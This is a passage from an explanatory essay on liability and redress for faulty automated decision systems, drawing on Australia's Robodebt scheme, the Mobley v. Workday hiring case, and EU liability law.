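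At the third stage an agency can review every case or cancel all the decisions at once. Suppose it has raised 10,000 debts averaging €2,000, and 20 percent are genuine. A proper review at €500 a case would cost €5 million and save €4 million in genuine debts. Cancelling everything would be cheaper and much faster, though 2,000 people would keep money they owe. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government first paid recognised victims a flat €30,000, but assessing each victim's full losses took years.

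### Why appeals correct so few cases

Suppose a system wrongly flags 10,000 people, 5 percent of them appeal, and 90 percent of the appeals succeed. The appeals correct 450 cases and leave 9,550 wrong. Better judges would hardly help, because even if every appeal succeeded, only 500 people would benefit.

| Share who appeal | Cases corrected | Cases still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 9,550 |
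| 20% | 1,800 | 8,200 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 5,500 |

More than half of the people affected would have to appeal for half of the errors to be corrected. Many do not know that software selected them, and some cannot spare the time or money.

A successful appeal corrects only one file, so an agency can lose 450 of 500 appeals and keep using the model. That loss rate should alarm its managers, who could then check a random 200 of the 9,500 cases that were not appealed to see how common the errors are.

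### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme grew out of a system that only prepared decisions. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had for years compared people's declared income with tax records. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer reviewed the file, in about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the department removed the officer from most cases and treated an unexplained mismatch as proof of a debt.

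#### Income averaging

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but employers told the tax office only the total for a period, which could be a whole year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

For example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then studies for the other 13. She claims benefits only while studying and correctly declares no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 (an illustrative rule), she appears to have received A$200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The department demands A$2,600 and can add a 10 percent penalty, although she owes nothing.

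Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

People could correct the figures online, but the department had designed the process to keep them away from its staff. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reproduces the inquiry's overview, recounts that officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Others logged in and confirmed the yearly total but were not warned that the software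 would average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

#### The warnings

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, doubted that averaging fitted the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and wrongly said that no new law was necessary |
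| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare charities, told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal | Officials gave him new in-house advice that cited no statute or case, and his report endorsed the calculations |
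| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members had cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |

In February 2015 a briefing told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the scheme would need new legislation. He signed the briefing and asked the departments to work on the change. The Cabinet proposal of early March left out the need for legislation. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the problem no longer existed.

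The tribunal cases show how an agency can lose appeals without changing its practice. The first tier of the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so people could not cite earlier successful appeals. Human Services could have appealed to a higher tier for an authoritative ruling. Instead, it found other evidence for the individual case and ignored the tribunal's reasoning.

#### How it stopped

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers warned in March that averaging had no legal basis. Human Services recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to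 that effect. On 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

Lawyers started a class action the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it, and the government then agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Nobody had to apply or prove anything. About 381,000 people were owed refunds, far more than the tribunal could have helped.

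#### The settlements

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts refunded or cancelled, from 2020 | A$1.76 billion |
| Class action settlement, 2020 | A$112 million |
| Further compensation, September 2025 | A$475 million |
| Legal costs and administration of the 2025 settlement | Up to about A$73.5 million |
| Total | About A$2.4 billion |

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* counts more than 440,000 people caught up in the scheme, while *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Most of the total payout is money that the government had no right to. Using the lower count, the compensation itself averages at most about A$1,300 per person, for a scheme that the inquiry linked to suicides.

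The second settlement was more than four times the first. The claimants had settled in 2020 without knowing how much officials had known. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, they reopened the case after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the new deal needed a court's approval.

#### The Royal Commission and the officials

The inquiry was a Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses and documents. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". She found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also concluded that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme.

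Sanctions came slowly. Holmes put referrals for possible civil and criminal action in a sealed chapter. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. When the government announced the second settlement, Cassandra Goldie, the head of ACOSS, said that those who designed and authorised the scheme had still not been held accountable.

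#### Reforms since 2023

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, that the departments track tribunal rulings raising wider legal problems, and that the tribunal publish those rulings.

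The government accepted the recommendations for the framework and the audit body in November 2023 (UTS, 2023). The Attorney-General's Department was still developing the framework, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, an article on the information commissioner's January 2026 review of agencies.

A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals tribunal in October 2024. The same law revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that can look at problems across many cases. The duty to mention automation in privacy policies takes effect on 10 December 2026. Carney concludes that people can again get individual errors corrected, but that the reforms neglect harm to whole groups and its causes within government. Based on the figures above, restoring the appeals route mainly helps the 5 percent who use it.

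### Dividing responsibility

When a system that prepares decisions is faulty, a provider, a deployer and a decision-maker are usually involved, and each can blame the others. The provider can say it supplied only a score, the deployer that it relied on the provider's tests, and the decision-maker that they followed the procedure. Sharing responsibility works better if it is based on who could have prevented the fault.

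| Fault in a benefits system | Who could most easily have prevented it | Whom the claimant can usually pursue |
|---|---|---|
| The training data are skewed | Provider | Deployer, for the resulting decision |
| The threshold is too low | Deployer | Deployer |
| An update changes the scores | Provider | Deployer, which may recover money under its contract |
| The official signs without reading the file | Decision-maker, and the managers who set the workload | Deployer |

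The deployer appears in every row of the last column because it issued the decision. This is convenient for the claimant, who knows which agency wrote to her and need not work out which company trained the model. It is fair only if the deployer can recover its losses, which depends on the terms it agreed with the vendor before anything went wrong. *The ghost in the bureaucracy* (Moloto, 2026), which discusses African governments that automate public services, argues that politicians cannot escape their constitutional liability by blaming software.

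The official who signed the decision rarely pays damages personally but may take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Disciplining an official who could not see the reasons for a score would not change the score.

Suing the deployer works badly in private hiring. Someone the same software screened out at a hundred companies would need to file a hundred lawsuits, each over a single rejection that could have many innocent explanations.

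### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and was rejected every time. He applied for one of them at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that employment discrimination laws did not apply to it because it only sells software.

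Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Her reasoning on agency runs as follows:

1. The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Appeal courts elsewhere have treated an outside company as an agent when an employer delegates a traditional employer's function to it.
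3. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions, and Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated them.
4. Nothing in the laws distinguishes between delegating a task to a person and delegating it to software.

The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it do not know. The employers would lack the intent that a claim of intentional discrimination requires, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable.

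Under this theory, a spreadsheet's maker would not be an employer's agent if the employer used the program to sort workers by date of birth and drop everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. That exclusion does not cover a tool that ranks applicants by its own model. The judge rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group regardless of intent.

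At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

#### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim against Workday as a group. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that she later extended this to applicants whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she let most of the claims under California law proceed, even for jobs outside California. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

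Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and also asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that it "made none of the decisions", that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

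The dispute now depends on whether one answer can settle everyone's claim. The plaintiffs argue that the same screening logic runs across Workday's customers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a Duane Morris podcast by lawyers who defend employers. Workday counters that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data.

Some of Workday's evidence cannot show whether a disputed feature raised the rejection rate. The company notes that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled the feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a case have mostly been rejected, so this comparison cannot isolate the feature's effect. Logs of scores and hiring results for all applicants could show it. The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete. Their expert did not analyse age because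 the data they obtained do not include it.

### "A human decided" as a defence

Workday says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. A company or agency can use this argument to claim that a law on automated decisions does not apply, or that the official's choice, rather than the software, caused the harm.

Courts have accepted the defense that a person made the final decision when that person had independent grounds for it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge had reasons besides the COMPAS risk score. Courts have been less receptive when the person seemed to contribute little. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's top court considered the credit score behind the bank's refusal, not just the refusal itself.

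A Dutch case about the ride-hailing company Uber shows how much depends on proof of human review. Uber had cut off drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed each case. A lower court accepted this in 2021. Uber made the same claim on appeal, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked what the reviewers had actually done. In April 2023 it reversed the ruling, finding that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic.

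An organisation that wants to rely on the defence therefore needs records of which documents the reviewer opened, how long she took and what she could change. Even these records show only that she did some work. The experiment on biased CV recommendations showed that people can read every file and still reproduce the tool's preference. A comparison with decisions made without the tool's output would be better evidence, but no court in these cases had one.

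### EU liability law

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026. The directive covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a customer's computer or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under their control.

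The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A fraud model that an agency already uses therefore normally stays under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product.

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because the evidence usually belongs to the company, the directive helps her get it:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
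2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company must prove otherwise.

A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced when someone else's act contributed to the damage, so a vendor could not lower what it owes a victim by blaming the official who signed the decision.

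These rules will rarely help people whom a preparatory system has harmed, because the directive compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Financial loss or discrimination alone does not qualify. A claimant who developed clinical depression after a faulty tool flagged her for fraud might win compensation from its maker, but one who lost only €2,000 in benefits could not.

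In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims based on fault, including those for harm to fundamental rights. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a party's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

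Victims of a biased CV ranker in the EU must rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it, but those facts are hard to get. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may count a refusal to tell her against the employer. An impact ratio from an audit would make such facts much easier to establish.

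### Representation and collective claims

In *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Anna Lenhart proposes involving affected people before a fault occurs. Her model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has for decades recruited and trained patients to take part in its oversight of new medicines. These patients comment on trial design, which outcomes to measure and how to weigh risks against benefits.

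Lenhart argues that technical tests cannot settle which definition of fairness to use when definitions conflict, so the people affected should have a say. Amsterdam faced this kind of choice when it picked one measure of wrong flags to equalise and another got worse. Under Lenhart's plan, the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, would test involving representatives of the people affected when it buys AI for consequential decisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in writing standards, and Congress could add a similar scheme to new laws.

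Representatives could also have told Robodebt's designers that casual workers have irregular pay. But the Amsterdam council that opposed Smart Check could not stop the pilot. Lenhart acknowledges the danger of "participation washing", in which an agency consults people without giving them influence. Giving representatives the right to a written reply, or to trigger an independent audit, would make that harder. Representatives who serve for years may also grow close to the agency. And no one person can speak for both a disabled claimant and a seasonal worker.

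Collective claims deal with harm that has already happened. In the CV example, the tool hid 300 of the 500 qualified applicants. If the employer had ten jobs, each qualified applicant should have had about a 2 percent chance of getting one. For an applicant who valued the job at €20,000 more than her next best option, the lost chance is worth €400, which is too little to pay a lawyer. Together, the 300 claims come to €120,000. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the Workday case similarly argue that cost and complexity make individual suits unrealistic.

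The age claim against Workday includes only people who sign up, while the proposed classes for the other claims could include millions of people automatically. A scheme that people must join has the same weakness as an appeal, because those who never learn of the software will not sign up. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a Reuters report in French, notes that experts think this lack of awareness may explain why so few lawsuits have been filed over AI hiring tools.

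In the EU, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to bring data protection claims for them. A separate directive lets approved bodies seek redress for groups of consumers, but a welfare claimant disputing an official decision would probably not count as a consumer.

Collective claims have drawbacks too. A company facing millions of claimants may settle a weak case rather than risk a ruinous verdict, and a standard payment can give too little to the people worst hurt. Robodebt is evidence that collective claims can still work where appeals fail, since the threat of losing one case led the government to repay everyone.

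### The objection that liability keeps useful tools out

If every error can lead to a lawsuit, vendors and agencies may abandon tools that do more good than harm. In the recruitment trial described earlier, applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were more likely to get and keep a job, but a small vendor facing that risk without insurance might never have offered such a product. Developers could also supply only large customers, or add a human signature that protects them legally but changes little.

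Defenders of liability answer that an agency is already liable for its staff's mistakes, so a tool that prevents mistakes should save it money. This assumes that mistakes made with the tool come to light as often as those staff make alone. Suppose staff working alone wrongly refuse 5,000 claims a year, a tool cuts this to 3,000, and each proven error costs the agency €1,000.

| Illustrative figures | Wrong refusals | Share that come to light | Cost to the agency |
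|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 5,000 | 5% | €250,000 |
| Staff with the tool, errors hard to trace | 3,000 | 5% | €150,000 |
| Staff with the tool, every error traced in the logs | 3,000 | 100% | €3,000,000 |

In the last row the agency pays €2.75 million more even though it makes 2,000 fewer mistakes, so it has a reason to reject the better system or to keep poor logs. The remedy is to look equally hard for errors with and without the tool, for example by sampling decisions at random whether or not software prepared them. If every wrong refusal came to light either way, the tool would save the agency €2 million a year.

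Liability can also prevent bigger losses by forcing operators to stop a faulty system early. The government expected Robodebt's budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme cost about A$2.4 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when the online system had raised averaged debts against fewer than 100,000 people.
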